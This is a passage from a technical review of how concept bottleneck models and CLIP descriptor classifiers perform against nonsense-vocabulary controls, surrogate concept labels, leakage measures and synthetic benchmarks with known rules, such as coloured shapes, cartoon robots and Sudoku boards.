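where φ is CLIP's similarity between the image and a descriptor d, and the sum runs over all the descriptors of the class. If an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 to three descriptors of a hen, the score for "hen" is 0.28. The class with the highest average wins. Every descriptor counts equally, so there are no weights to learn.

The text for each descriptor also contains the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak". Menon and Vondrick included it because descriptors are relative. A "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. With the smallest of four CLIP models, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet and from 43.8% to 48.9% on satellite images. It rose by only 0.6 points on CUB's birds. The descriptors had some of the same faults as the concept lists for CBMs. GPT-3 described the taste and smell of jackfruit,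 and for the scooter brand Vespa it described a wasp, the Italian meaning of the word.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gain came from the descriptors' meaning. Some of it came from the wording of the prompt. When every text opens with "A photo of a", CLIP reaches 62.0% on ImageNet with class names alone, and the descriptors add only 1.1 points. To explain the rest, they gave every class the same randomly chosen GPT-3 descriptors, which could not help distinguish the classes. Most of the gain remained. They then developed WaffleCLIP, which doesn't use GPT-3 and instead attaches random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m") to each class name.

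| Text attached to the class name | Average accuracy over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The same random GPT-3 descriptors for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for the class, with their words shuffled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for a different class | 55.03% |

The nonsense descriptors did as well as the real ones. With a larger CLIP model, the real descriptors scored slightly higher, 69.14% to 68.95%. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to averaging. Each wording gives a slightly distorted vector for the class, and averaging 30 wordings cancels part of the distortion, whatever the extra words mean.

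In the last row of the table, descriptors from the wrong class lowered accuracy by 2.3 points compared with no descriptors, so CLIP does respond to what descriptors mean. The nonsense matched the real descriptors because correct details add little once CLIP is given the class name.

The equal averages don't mean that real and random descriptors lead to the same decisions. Roth and colleagues counted the predictions that changed, for better or worse, when they added text to the class name. Real descriptors consistently changed more predictions than random ones, even on datasets where the random ones were more accurate, such as satellite images (44.3% for random, 43.3% for real). The real descriptors evidently corrected some predictions and spoiled others. Combining the two kinds of text also improved accuracy. With a general hint such as "food" in the prompt, random text averaged 59.5%, and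 adding GPT-3's descriptors raised this to 60.2%.

### Taking the class name out

WaffleCLIP provides less evidence about CBMs than its result suggests, because it keeps the class name in every prompt. CLIP can still use the word "hen" in "A photo of a hen, which has jmhj". WaffleCLIP therefore tests whether descriptions add anything to a class name. A CBM's descriptions have to work without one, since the usual filters remove class names from its vocabulary.

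Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, separated the effect of the descriptors' meaning from the effect of repeating the class name. They first used the class name in only one text and left it out of all the descriptors. Adding GPT-3's descriptors then raised accuracy only from 61.87% to 61.99% on ImageNet and from 51.69% to 51.79% on CUB. Most of the earlier gain must therefore have come from repeating the class name with different text around it.

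They then removed the class name completely and used descriptions from Meta's language model Llama 3. As a control, they assigned descriptions to classes at random.

| Descriptions, without class names | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the class | 11.65% | 3.47% | 21.36% |
| Assigned at random | 0.08% | 0.43% | 0.11% |
| Chance | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.27% |

Without class names, the control's accuracy drops to chance, so any accuracy above chance comes from the content of the descriptions. The descriptions alone still classify images poorly, particularly images of birds. Ma and colleagues got much better results, including 50.1% on ImageNet, by using sample images of each class to select descriptions that separate similar classes. That figure is not comparable with the 11.65%, because their method first uses the class names to narrow each image to three candidate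 classes.

Nonsense concepts perform poorly here because nothing in the system can adapt to them, whereas a CBM's final layer learns its weights from labelled images. In Label-free CBM, that layer isn't given the class each concept was proposed for, such as cardinals for GPT-3's "red head", so assigning the concepts to different classes would change nothing. The layer can also learn to use scores that have no sensible connection to any class, so nonsense concepts perform much better in a CBM.

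### Random words in a trained classifier

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, the paper that introduced LM4CV, tested nonsense in a classifier of this trained kind. The concept scores are CLIP's similarities between an image and each phrase, with no class names in the prompts, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from them. The researchers compared three vocabularies on CUB:

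- attributes written by GPT-3
- random phrases of one to five words from the whole English vocabulary
- phrases that combine one to three random colours with the word "wings".

With 512 phrases, the random words were as accurate as GPT-3's attributes. With 256 they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply. This pattern is consistent with the size of this CLIP model's image vectors, which have 512 entries. Yan and colleagues suggest that the vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular, so 512 of them preserve all the information in the image vector.

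The "wings" phrases showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than random words in long lists and better in short ones. "Red wings" and "yellow wings" have similar vectors, so a long list of such phrases measures the same few things repeatedly, while random words cover more of the image vector. In a short list, neither vocabulary covers much, and the phrases have the advantage of being about birds. A comparison at a single length could therefore have favoured either vocabulary, depending on the length chosen.

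The choice of phrases also matters most when the list is short. Yan and colleagues used the class labels to search GPT-3's output for a few useful attributes. With 32 attributes for the 200 bird species in CUB, their selection reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for attributes sampled evenly from the same output. With eight attributes, the figures were 31.7% and 7.0%. Selecting 32 attributes from those GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes worked just as well, with 60.4% accuracy on CUB. ImageNet includes many birds, so these attributes are not nonsense, but the result shows that even a short list that gives accurate classification need not reflect what the language model knows about the species in question.

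Most real vocabularies are fairly large. Label-free CBM has 370 concepts for CUB and LaBo uses 10,000 by default, both more than the 256 concepts at which random words were still competitive. The comparison isn't exact, because Yan and colleagues did not limit how many concepts each class could use.

### Roman law and random strings

Tapli and colleagues, whose set of methods is called CBM-Suite, built two control vocabularies. For the first, they extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and removed words with similar meanings. The resulting concepts include "magistrate", "ecclesiastical" and "mancipatio", a Roman ceremony for transferring property. The second has 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "qkfns". The real vocabulary was the list that GPT-3 had written for Label-free CBM.

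They trained the models on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The concept labels came from SAIL, a vision-language model whose scores vary more widely than CLIP's. With a linear concept layer, as in Label-free CBM, both control vocabularies gave accuracy above 85%. GPT-3's concepts gave 88%, or 90% if the final layer also learned to imitate a classifier that doesn't use concepts. A user of the Roman law model would see a correct prediction with "jurisprudentes" and "fifth" among the reasons listed for it.

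The nonlinear concept layer is meant to fix this. With it, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowers accuracy by the roughly 25 points noted above, and results vary more between training runs. Accuracy now depends on the vocabulary, which is an improvement on a model that is nearly as accurate with any list.

The repair is only partial, because the nonlinear model still reached about 60% accuracy with random strings, compared with about 85.5% with GPT-3's concepts. Chance is 1% with 100 classes, so the model with random strings kept about 70% of the advantage over guessing that it had with GPT-3's concepts. The information behind those correct predictions must come from the images through the concept scores, and does not depend on what the names mean. The model with sensible names could use the same kind of information.

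Imitation training may make this worse because it rewards the final layer for using any information about the image in the scores, whether or not it matches the names. The comparison with random strings included only the model with imitation training, so it doesn't show how the simpler nonlinear model would have performed.

### Scoring a vocabulary before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to compare vocabularies without training a classifier at all. The idea is that a good vocabulary describes each image with a few strong concepts, while an irrelevant one fits every image about equally badly. To measure this, they:

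1. compute a vision-language model's similarity between an image and every concept, and standardise the scores using their mean and spread over the training data
2. keep the 100 highest scores for the image
3. turn them into shares p that add up to 1, using a softmax
4. calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p
5. average the entropy over all images.

LaBo uses the same formula, with the opposite sign, to measure how specific a phrase is to particular classes. LaBo applies it to one phrase across all classes, whereas here it applies to one image across many concepts.

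If there are three concepts with standardised scores of 3, 0 and 0, their shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 and the entropy is 0.37. If the three scores are equal, each share is one third and the entropy is ln 3 = 1.10, the maximum for three concepts. With 100 concepts, the maximum is ln 100 = 4.605. An image whose shares are spread evenly over e^H concepts has an entropy of H, and the table gives e^H in brackets. The relevant vocabularies are GPT-3's lists for ImageNet100 and Places365 and the expert attributes for CUB.

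| Vocabulary, scored with SAIL | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 (39) | 4.305 (74) | 3.077 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.504 (90) | 4.491 (89) | 4.505 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.565 (96) | 4.553 (95) | 4.566 (96) |

The order is right on every dataset. It stays the same on ImageNet100 if the calculation keeps 10 or 250 concepts instead of 100. A second version of the measure, which averages the scores within each class before calculating the entropy, gives the same order.

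The margin for birds is small, though. Expert attributes score 4.305 and Roman law scores 4.491, both close to the ceiling. The expert attributes probably score this high because of how many apply to each bird, not because they are poor. CUB's attributes answer 28 questions about each bird, so an accurate description of a single photograph involves many concepts at once, and the measure penalises full descriptions even if every detail is correct.

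The ranking also depends on the vision-language model. Tapli and colleagues repeated the calculation with CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP. Each cell below gives the result for the relevant vocabulary first and the Roman law vocabulary second.

| Model | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 / 4.504 | 4.305 / 4.491 | 3.077 / 4.505 |
| CLIP | 4.479 / 4.480 | 4.456 / 4.422 | 4.482 / 4.472 |
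| FLAIR | 4.545 / 4.511 | 4.459 / 4.533 | 4.534 / 4.531 |
| SigLIP | 4.494 / 4.534 | 4.463 / 4.534 | 4.512 / 4.539 |

The Roman law vocabulary beats the relevant one in four of the twelve comparisons. With CLIP, the model that most CBMs use, it beats the experts' bird attributes and GPT-3's list for scenes, and it loses by only 0.001 on ImageNet100. Random strings lose to the relevant vocabulary in all twelve. The measure therefore distinguishes real concepts from strings of letters, but it doesn't reliably distinguish them from real words on the wrong subject. A designer choosing between two plausible lists from a language model has to make a harder distinction than either of these.

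Keeping the top 100 scores doesn't fully correct for the length of the list. Suppose an image's scores were independent noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top 100 of 370 concepts, roughly the length of a CUB list, would include many middling scores, and their entropy would be about 4.42. The top 100 of 2,500 would all be high and close together, with an entropy of about 4.51. Length alone could therefore explain some of the difference between the expert attributes and the random strings.

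The measure also doesn't compare classes with one another. If "crest" dominates the scores of both cardinals and blue jays, both species have a low entropy, even though "crest" can't separate them. The values can't be compared across datasets or vision-language models, and Tapli and colleagues say that no single threshold marks a good vocabulary. Since the measure uses the vision-language model's own scores and no classifier, it can't test grounding or reliance.

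Tapli and colleagues also tested whether entropy could be used to remove nonsense from a list of concepts. They mixed bird attributes with random strings, which made up 25% of the list, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Only 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings. When they removed concepts at random, 13.7% were strings, well below the expected 25%. The method doesn't look ready for use as a filter for individual concepts.

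### Random directions on CIFAR-100

Random words still carry a little meaning, since "foot" and "loud" both call pictures to mind. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a control with no words. Each of their random concepts is a vector of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to length 1, and its score measures how far an image's vector points in that direction. They froze these directions and trained only the final layer, with the usual penalty to make it sparse. The design follows Midavaine and colleagues' 2024 reproducibility study of Post-hoc CBM.

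The researchers compared each real vocabulary with an equal number of random directions. The real vocabularies came from labelled images, ConceptNet and GPT-3, and the models included Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. On CIFAR-100, the real concepts were about as accurate as the random directions. Experiments on CUB, CIFAR-10 and artificial images of coloured shapes gave similar results, with the real concepts at most marginally more accurate.

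This seems to conflict with the results of Srivastava and colleagues, whose model with random concepts was far less accurate than VLG-CBM on CIFAR-100. The results probably differ because Srivastava and colleagues allowed five nonzero weights per class in the final layer, whereas Schmalwasser and colleagues encouraged sparsity without fixing the number. Each random direction carries a little information about everything, so the final layer needs many of them, while a single real concept that suits a class can be more useful for identifying it.

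### Designing a fair control

A fair control differs from the real vocabulary only in its meaning. The image network, scoring method, training procedure and list length should all stay the same. GPT-3's list for ImageNet has 4,751 concepts, but Tapli and colleagues compared it with 2,500 random strings. Classifiers built on nonsense become more accurate as the list grows, so a short control can make the real concepts look better than they are. The difference may be small when both lists are this long, but it would matter a great deal with 64 concepts against 32. Filters can also shorten the control. Label-free CBM's check for presence in the images, for example, may remove much of the nonsense, and the designer then has to draw more until the lengths match. Since the results of Yan and colleagues reverse between long and short lists, it is also worth repeating the comparison at several lengths.

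The two models must also be equally sparse, and using the same sparsity penalty for both doesn't guarantee this. A model with random concepts may match the real model's accuracy only because it keeps 40 weights per class instead of 20. Comparing the two at the same number of effective concepts (NEC) avoids this problem.

The kind of nonsense determines what we can conclude when real concepts do better. If they beat random strings such as "qkfns", the vision-language model may simply handle English better. A comparison with terms from Roman law rules out that explanation, because most of them are real words. Phrases such as "red wings" are also about birds, so a vocabulary that beats them must contain something more useful than a general connection with birds.

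Experiments need more than one random list because the results vary from list to list. When Roth and colleagues swapped descriptors between classes on satellite images, accuracy averaged 33.6% over seven random draws, with a spread of about 4 points either way. A single draw could have made the loss of accuracy look much larger or smaller. Tapli and colleagues trained each model ten times from different starting weights, which measures only the variation from training. Measuring how much the choice of strings matters requires a new list for every run.

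## Tests against known concept labels

To test whether the unit named "red head" detects red heads, researchers need images whose concepts are already known, so they can check each concept score against the right answer. Replacing a vocabulary with nonsense can't show this. Most experiments on labelled images start from the right concepts and test whether a model scores them correctly, whereas BC-LLM's simulated hospital outcomes tested whether a system can find the right concepts.

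Photographs with human labels are the most realistic test material, but the labels contain mistakes, and nobody knows the exact rule that maps concepts to classes. The designer of computer-generated images knows both the correct labels and the rule.

### Machine labels and human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared CBMs trained on surrogate labels with an ordinary CBM trained on the datasets' own labels. They used three datasets:

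- CUB, with the usual 112 attributes
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities with 39 attributes such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs", where the task is to predict the person's gender
- Shapes3d, computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, where the task is to tell whether the picture contains a red pill.

The study gave every model the dataset's own concept names instead of a list from a language model, so it tests how well models label concepts, not how well a language model chooses them. Some of these names are hard to apply. Shapes3d has eight sizes, from "miniscule object" to "enormous object", and a labeller that processes one picture at a time has no reference for where "slightly big" ends and "big" begins. CelebA's concepts include "attractive", which people also disagree about.

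The surrogate labels came from CLIP, Grounding DINO (the object detector used in VLG-CBM), and LLaVA-Phi3 (a small model that answers questions about images). Each cell in the table gives precision, the share of the labeller's detections that match the dataset's labels, followed by recall, the share of the concepts present that the labeller detects.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
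| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's figures probably overstate how well it would work for a designer with no concept labels, because Debole and colleagues needed such labels to get yes-or-no answers from it. They used them to train a small classifier for each concept on CLIP's image vectors. They suspect that the labellers failed on Shapes3d because its artificial scenes look unlike the models' training images, since the models can surely recognise colours and shapes in general.

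### The bird detector's high precision

Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on CUB needs an explanation, because the detector was much less precise on the other two datasets, and Srivastava and colleagues' own check on CUB found that only 72% of its detections were correct.

This is probably because VLG-CBM searches each training image only for the concepts listed for its class, as *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* also does. If Debole and colleagues kept this procedure and used CUB's majority-vote labels, which give every crow black wings, the detector would have high precision almost automatically. It would search a crow photograph only for the attributes of crows, so any box it drew for "black wing" would count as correct, even a box around a branch.

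CelebA and Shapes3d have only two classes each, and most concepts occur in both, so knowing an image's class rules out few concepts. The detector's low precision on these datasets is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the paper doesn't state how the researchers prompted the detector for CUB.

The paper gives the prompt for LLaVA, the labeller, and it begins by naming the image's true class. For a bird, the prompt gives the species before the question about the wing. For a celebrity, it gives the person's gender, which LLaVA could use to answer questions about moustaches and lipstick. In both cases, LLaVA would already have the class that the classifier later has to predict.

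### Accurate classes from inaccurate concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained the models and measured their class F1 and concept AUC. Class F1 combines precision and recall for the class predictions. Concept AUC measures how well each unit ranks images with its concept above images without it, averaged over the units. Each cell gives the class F1 first and the concept AUC second.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
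|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with the dataset's labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CelebA, all four machine-labelled models predict the class at least as well as the CBM with human labels, but their concept AUC is at most 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the human-labelled model. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM use CLIP's image network on this dataset, while the CBM with human labels uses a smaller ResNet-18. This may explain why those two models predict the class slightly better, but a stronger network should have improved their concept scores too.

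The AUC figures are odd because chance is 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that the units usually rank images without the concept above images with it. Debole and colleagues attribute the low values to poor surrogate labels, but labels that were merely noisy would pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. The figures may not be on the usual scale. Either way, they are useful for comparing models but not for judging how far a model is from chance.

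On CUB, Label-free CBM predicts the class almost as well as the CBM with human labels (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept scores are far worse. Both models use an image network already trained to recognise CUB's 200 species. LaBo doesn't, and Debole and colleagues attribute its low F1 to this. VLG-CBM has the best concept AUC of the machine-labelled models, at 0.79. This is weaker evidence of grounding than it seems, because a unit can match species-wide labels by recognising the species rather than the concept.

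The class scores on CUB are also lower than those in the systems' original papers, which used between 370 and several thousand concepts from language models. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list conveys more information about the class, whether or not its concepts mean anything. The experiments with random words and random directions also suggest this.

### A leakage score, step by step

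A low concept AUC shows that a unit is poorly grounded. Debole and colleagues built a leakage score to measure how much class information the concept scores carry beyond their concepts. It is based on the idea that concepts only weakly related to the class shouldn't predict it well.

1. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. They train a linear classifier to predict the class from the true labels of the weakest concept alone, and another from the model's scores for that concept.
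3. They record how far the F1 of the second classifier exceeds that of the first, counting a negative gap as zero.
4. They repeat this with the two weakest concepts, then the three weakest, and so on up to the full list.
5. They add up the gaps and divide by the largest total possible, which a model would reach if its scores predicted the class perfectly at every step.

With three concepts, the calculation might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

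| Concepts used | F1 from true labels | F1 from concept scores | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eyes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Narrow eyes, smiling | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Narrow eyes, smiling, moustache | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |

The gaps add up to 0.55 and the largest possible gaps to 1.00, so the leakage score is 0.55. Most of it comes from the first row. The score of the "narrow eyes" unit predicts gender well, even though knowing whether someone has narrow eyes does little to help predict their gender.

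On CelebA, the CBM with human labels had a leakage score of 0.41, LaBo 0.42, Label-free CBM 0.53, VLG-CBM 0.92 and the model with LLaVA's labels 0.99. The last score may be partly due to the prompt, which named the class. Although LaBo and the CBM with human labels had similar scores, LaBo leaked a little through every concept, while the CBM with human labels leaked mainly through a few, especially "big lips" and "bald".

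A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. VLG-CBM scored only 0.06 on Shapes3d, but its class F1 there was 0.52, so its units had little information to leak. On CUB, every machine-labelled model scored 0.02 or less, and the CBM with human labels scored 0.10. If all photographs of a species share the same 112 labels, the true labels nearly identify the species on their own, and the concept scores can hardly predict it better. The ranking in the first step is also doubtful for CUB, because correlation requires numerical classes and the 200 species are numbered arbitrarily.

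Debole and colleagues also tested whether each unit contains information only about its own concept. They trained a model to predict the true labels from the units and measured how widely each unit's influence spread across the concepts. The score is 1 if every unit helps to predict a single concept and 0 if every unit helps to predict all of them equally. On CelebA, the CBM with human labels scored 0.74, the one with LLaVA's labels 0.39, and the other three between 0.21 and 0.29. In the models based on CLIP, the units for "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were the most mixed up with other concepts.

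### Artificial shapes with a known rule

None of these measures shows what would happen if the final layer used the concepts as their names suggest. Nobody can test this exactly on real photographs, because nobody knows the right weights. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested it on Elements, a dataset of simple objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Each picture in their task contains one object, and the class is that object's combination of the three attributes. There are 36 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.03.

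They kept each trained concept layer and attached two classifiers to it. One learned its weights from the data, as usual, and the other applied the true rule for deriving classes from concepts.

| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
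| DINOv3, a newer vision model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier is nearly perfect in every row. When the true rule replaces it, accuracy is 0.54 with the concepts labelled by CLIP and barely better than guessing with those labelled by Grounding DINO. The learned classifier's accuracy alone would give a user no reason to prefer one concept layer to another.

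Concept predictions can be 85% accurate and still give 4% accuracy on the class, partly because most concepts are absent from most pictures. Suppose the 36 classes come from four shapes, three colours and three textures, which makes ten concepts. Each object has three of them, so a layer that always predicts "absent" is right 70% of the time.

The other reason is that the class depends on all three attributes at once. Suppose the picture shows a red striped square. The units for "square" and "striped" give 0.9 and 0.8, "red" gives 0.40, "green" gives 0.45, and the rest are close to 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, nine of the ten concepts are correct, and only "red" is missed. If the rule picks the class whose three attributes have the highest total, it chooses a green striped square. If every picture had one such error, concept accuracy would be 90% and class accuracy would be 0. The learned classifier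 could still be right every time, because it can learn that this pattern of scores means a red striped square.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also found the opposite combination in another concept layer, which they trained with correct labels but on pictures of several objects that all shared the concept. Its concept accuracy on the single-object task was only 0.70, yet the true rule reached 0.99. This would happen if each unit's scores all fell below the cut-off but were in the right order. Concept accuracy at a fixed cut-off is therefore a poor guide to whether the scores can support the right decision.

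A third measure is the angle between a unit's direction in the network's vector space and the direction learned from correct labels. It is no more dependable than the other two. The layer trained on randomly flipped labels was 98% accurate, but its similarity was 0.02, about as low as that of the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels.

A concept layer trained on correct labels can still be poor if the labeled images differ from the task's images. Post-hoc CBM often learns concepts from a separate collection of images. When Schmalwasser and colleagues taught a model "striped" and the other concepts from abstract patterns, it was 98% accurate on similar patterns but only 77% accurate on the task's objects. The true rule scored 0.21, while the learned classifier scored 1.00.

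They also found a way to predict this loss without any concept labels for the task. They train a classifier on the network's outputs to identify which of the two collections an image came from. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the difference between the collections as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no errors. The correlation between this estimate and the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels.

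### Which label errors do harm

Random errors in a quarter of the labels did almost no damage on Elements, but the errors made by CLIP and Grounding DINO did a great deal. Schmalwasser and colleagues derived a condition meant to explain the difference.

Write c\* for the true label of a concept in an image, c̃ for the surrogate label and ĉ for the unit's score, and let fⱼ be one of the image network's output numbers, or features. The unit is linear, as in Label-free CBM. Training changes the weight on each feature until no further change reduces the error. For squared error, and for the usual yes-or-no loss, that point is where

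mean[(ĉ − c̃) fⱼ] = 0 for every feature j.

If the true labels had been available, training would stop only where mean[(ĉ − c\*) fⱼ] = 0. Adding and subtracting c̃ splits this quantity into two parts:

mean[(ĉ − c\*) fⱼ] = mean[(ĉ − c̃) fⱼ] + mean[(c̃ − c\*) fⱼ].

The first part is zero because training on the surrogate labels has finished, which leaves the average product of the label error, c̃ − c\*, and the feature. If this average is zero for every feature, the unit is exactly as good as one trained on true labels, however many labels are wrong. Otherwise, training on the true labels would have produced different weights.

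Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that marks "boat" wherever it detects water. Four photographs are enough to show the effect, with the water feature set to 1 for a lake and −1 for dry land.

| Photograph | Water feature | True "boat" label | Labels that follow the water | Labels with scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
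| Empty field | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat on a trailer | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Water is uncorrelated with boats in these photographs, so a unit trained on the true labels gives it a weight of 0. Both sets of surrogate labels contain two errors. In the set that follows the water, the errors are +1 for the empty lake and −1 for the trailer. Multiplying each error by the feature gives +1, which averages to 0.5 over the four photographs, so the unit learns a weight of 0.5 and detects water. In the scattered set, the errors are −1 and +1 on the two lakes, so they cancel and the weight stays at 0.

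The condition is stricter than necessary, and random flips don't quite meet it. A flip can only remove a concept that is present or add one that is absent, so the errors are negatively correlated with the concept and with the features that signal it. With 25% of labels flipped, striped objects have an average label of 0.75 instead of 1, and other objects 0.25 instead of 0. The unit learns a narrower range of values, but a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two groups. This separation fails only as the share of flipped labels approaches one half. Schmalwasser and colleagues found hardly any significant correlations between random flips and single features, even with 40% of labels flipped, probably because each feature on its own is only weakly related to a concept.

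Surrogate labels behaved differently. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the network's features, on Elements and for the 50 CUB attributes that the researchers checked. This supports the claim that the labellers make systematic mistakes. It doesn't follow that the correlation measures the damage:

| Labeller | Average error correlation | Accuracy with the true rule |
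|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.142 | 0.04 |
| CLIP | 0.152 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.155 | 0.78 |

Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by the correlation criterion, but judged against the true rule, the three labellers rank in exactly the opposite order. The differences in correlation are tiny, so the order by correlation may mean little. Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so the researchers recommend looking at size as well. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the shapes, probably because it was trained on natural photographs and not on figures on white backgrounds. If it missed every square, its error would be −1 for squares and 0 for everything else. That error would correlate with a feature exactly as strongly as squares themselves do, which may be only weakly, even though the labels would contain no information about squares.

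Averaging further obscures the problem. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, but the rule also depends on texture. The correlation is more useful for finding concepts with systematic errors than for choosing a labeller, and both uses require the true labels that surrogate labels are supposed to replace.

### Robots with a hidden rule

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 and found that 72 use CUB. They built synthetic benchmarks in which a researcher can change one thing at a time, such as the concept list, the labels or the sharpness of the images.

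In one benchmark, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents". A program scores each robot by its features. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. The program then subtracts 16.5, and a robot with a positive total is probably a Glorp. For example, a robot whose only scored features are a closed mouth, a round body and pointy feet has 3.5 points and is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees lowers the total to 0.5 and the chance that it is a Glorp to 89%. Adding elbows as well lowers the total to −1.5, and the robot is almost certainly a Drent. Knees therefore matter only in close cases, and the models can't detect them at 32 by 32 pixels.

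The researchers trained CBMs on several concept lists. Then, for robots whose predictions seemed likely to change if the concept values were corrected, they supplied the true value of every concept.

| Concept list | Source of labels | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the rule | True values | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list from the training robots | True values | 77.6% | 85.7% |
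| The same list | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | CLIP | 72.7% | 64.1% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%, so only the first model beat it after corrections. The second list has a gap in relevance because it includes only the six types of feet found on the training robots, out of ten in total. With every listed concept corrected, the model using this list was right about 92% of robots with those six types and 77% of the rest.

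In the last two rows, correcting the models with true values lowered their accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections, but replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no, instead of the true value. This changed no answers, so a model that relied only on the answers would have kept its accuracy. Among the robots that received corrections, accuracy fell by 7.8 points with Gemini's list, the same loss as with the true values. With the annotator's list and CLIP's labels, it fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true values. Most of the loss came from overwriting the exact scores, which contained information that the yes-or-no answers don't. The researchers conclude that the models rely on this extra information, known as leakage.

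The table overstates how much of this is due to the labels, because the designs differ too. The models in the first two rows learned their final layers from yes-or-no values, so rounding doesn't hurt them. The other two are Label-free CBMs, which learn from graded scores. A correction moves a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its range, which also erases real differences of degree. But Skirzyński and colleagues tested three other designs that stayed the same for every list. One of them, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, kept its accuracy of 86.1% when they corrected all the annotator's concepts. With CLIP's labels for the same list, corrections lowered its accuracy from 82.1% to 73.8%. Another rose from 74.0% to 84.3% with true labels and fell from 83.8% to 72.9% with CLIP's. The third lost almost no accuracy with CLIP's labels, but it also gained none from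 corrections.

Real images gave similar results. On Derm7pt, a collection of skin lesion images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept to match its label raised an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% but lowered a Label-free CBM's slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%. On 25 of CUB's species, with concept labels for each photograph, the same correction raised the ordinary CBM's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and cut the Label-free CBM's from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB figures come from a single run, but a drop that large indicates that the Label-free CBM was not using those concepts as a person would understand them.

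In the second benchmark, small errors in grounding add up quickly. A model checks a picture of a completed Sudoku for 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 hold. With sharp images, the detectors were right 97.5% of the time, but 25% of boards had at least one wrong concept. With blurred images, the detectors were right 92.3% of the time, and 59% of boards had an error. If the errors had been independent, the shares of boards with an error would have been about 50% and 89%, so the errors must cluster on difficult boards. The CBM had to leave a board to a human whenever it couldn't meet a target accuracy of 99%. It handled 80% of the sharp boards and 59% of the blurred ones.

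### Better labellers and calibrated uncertainty

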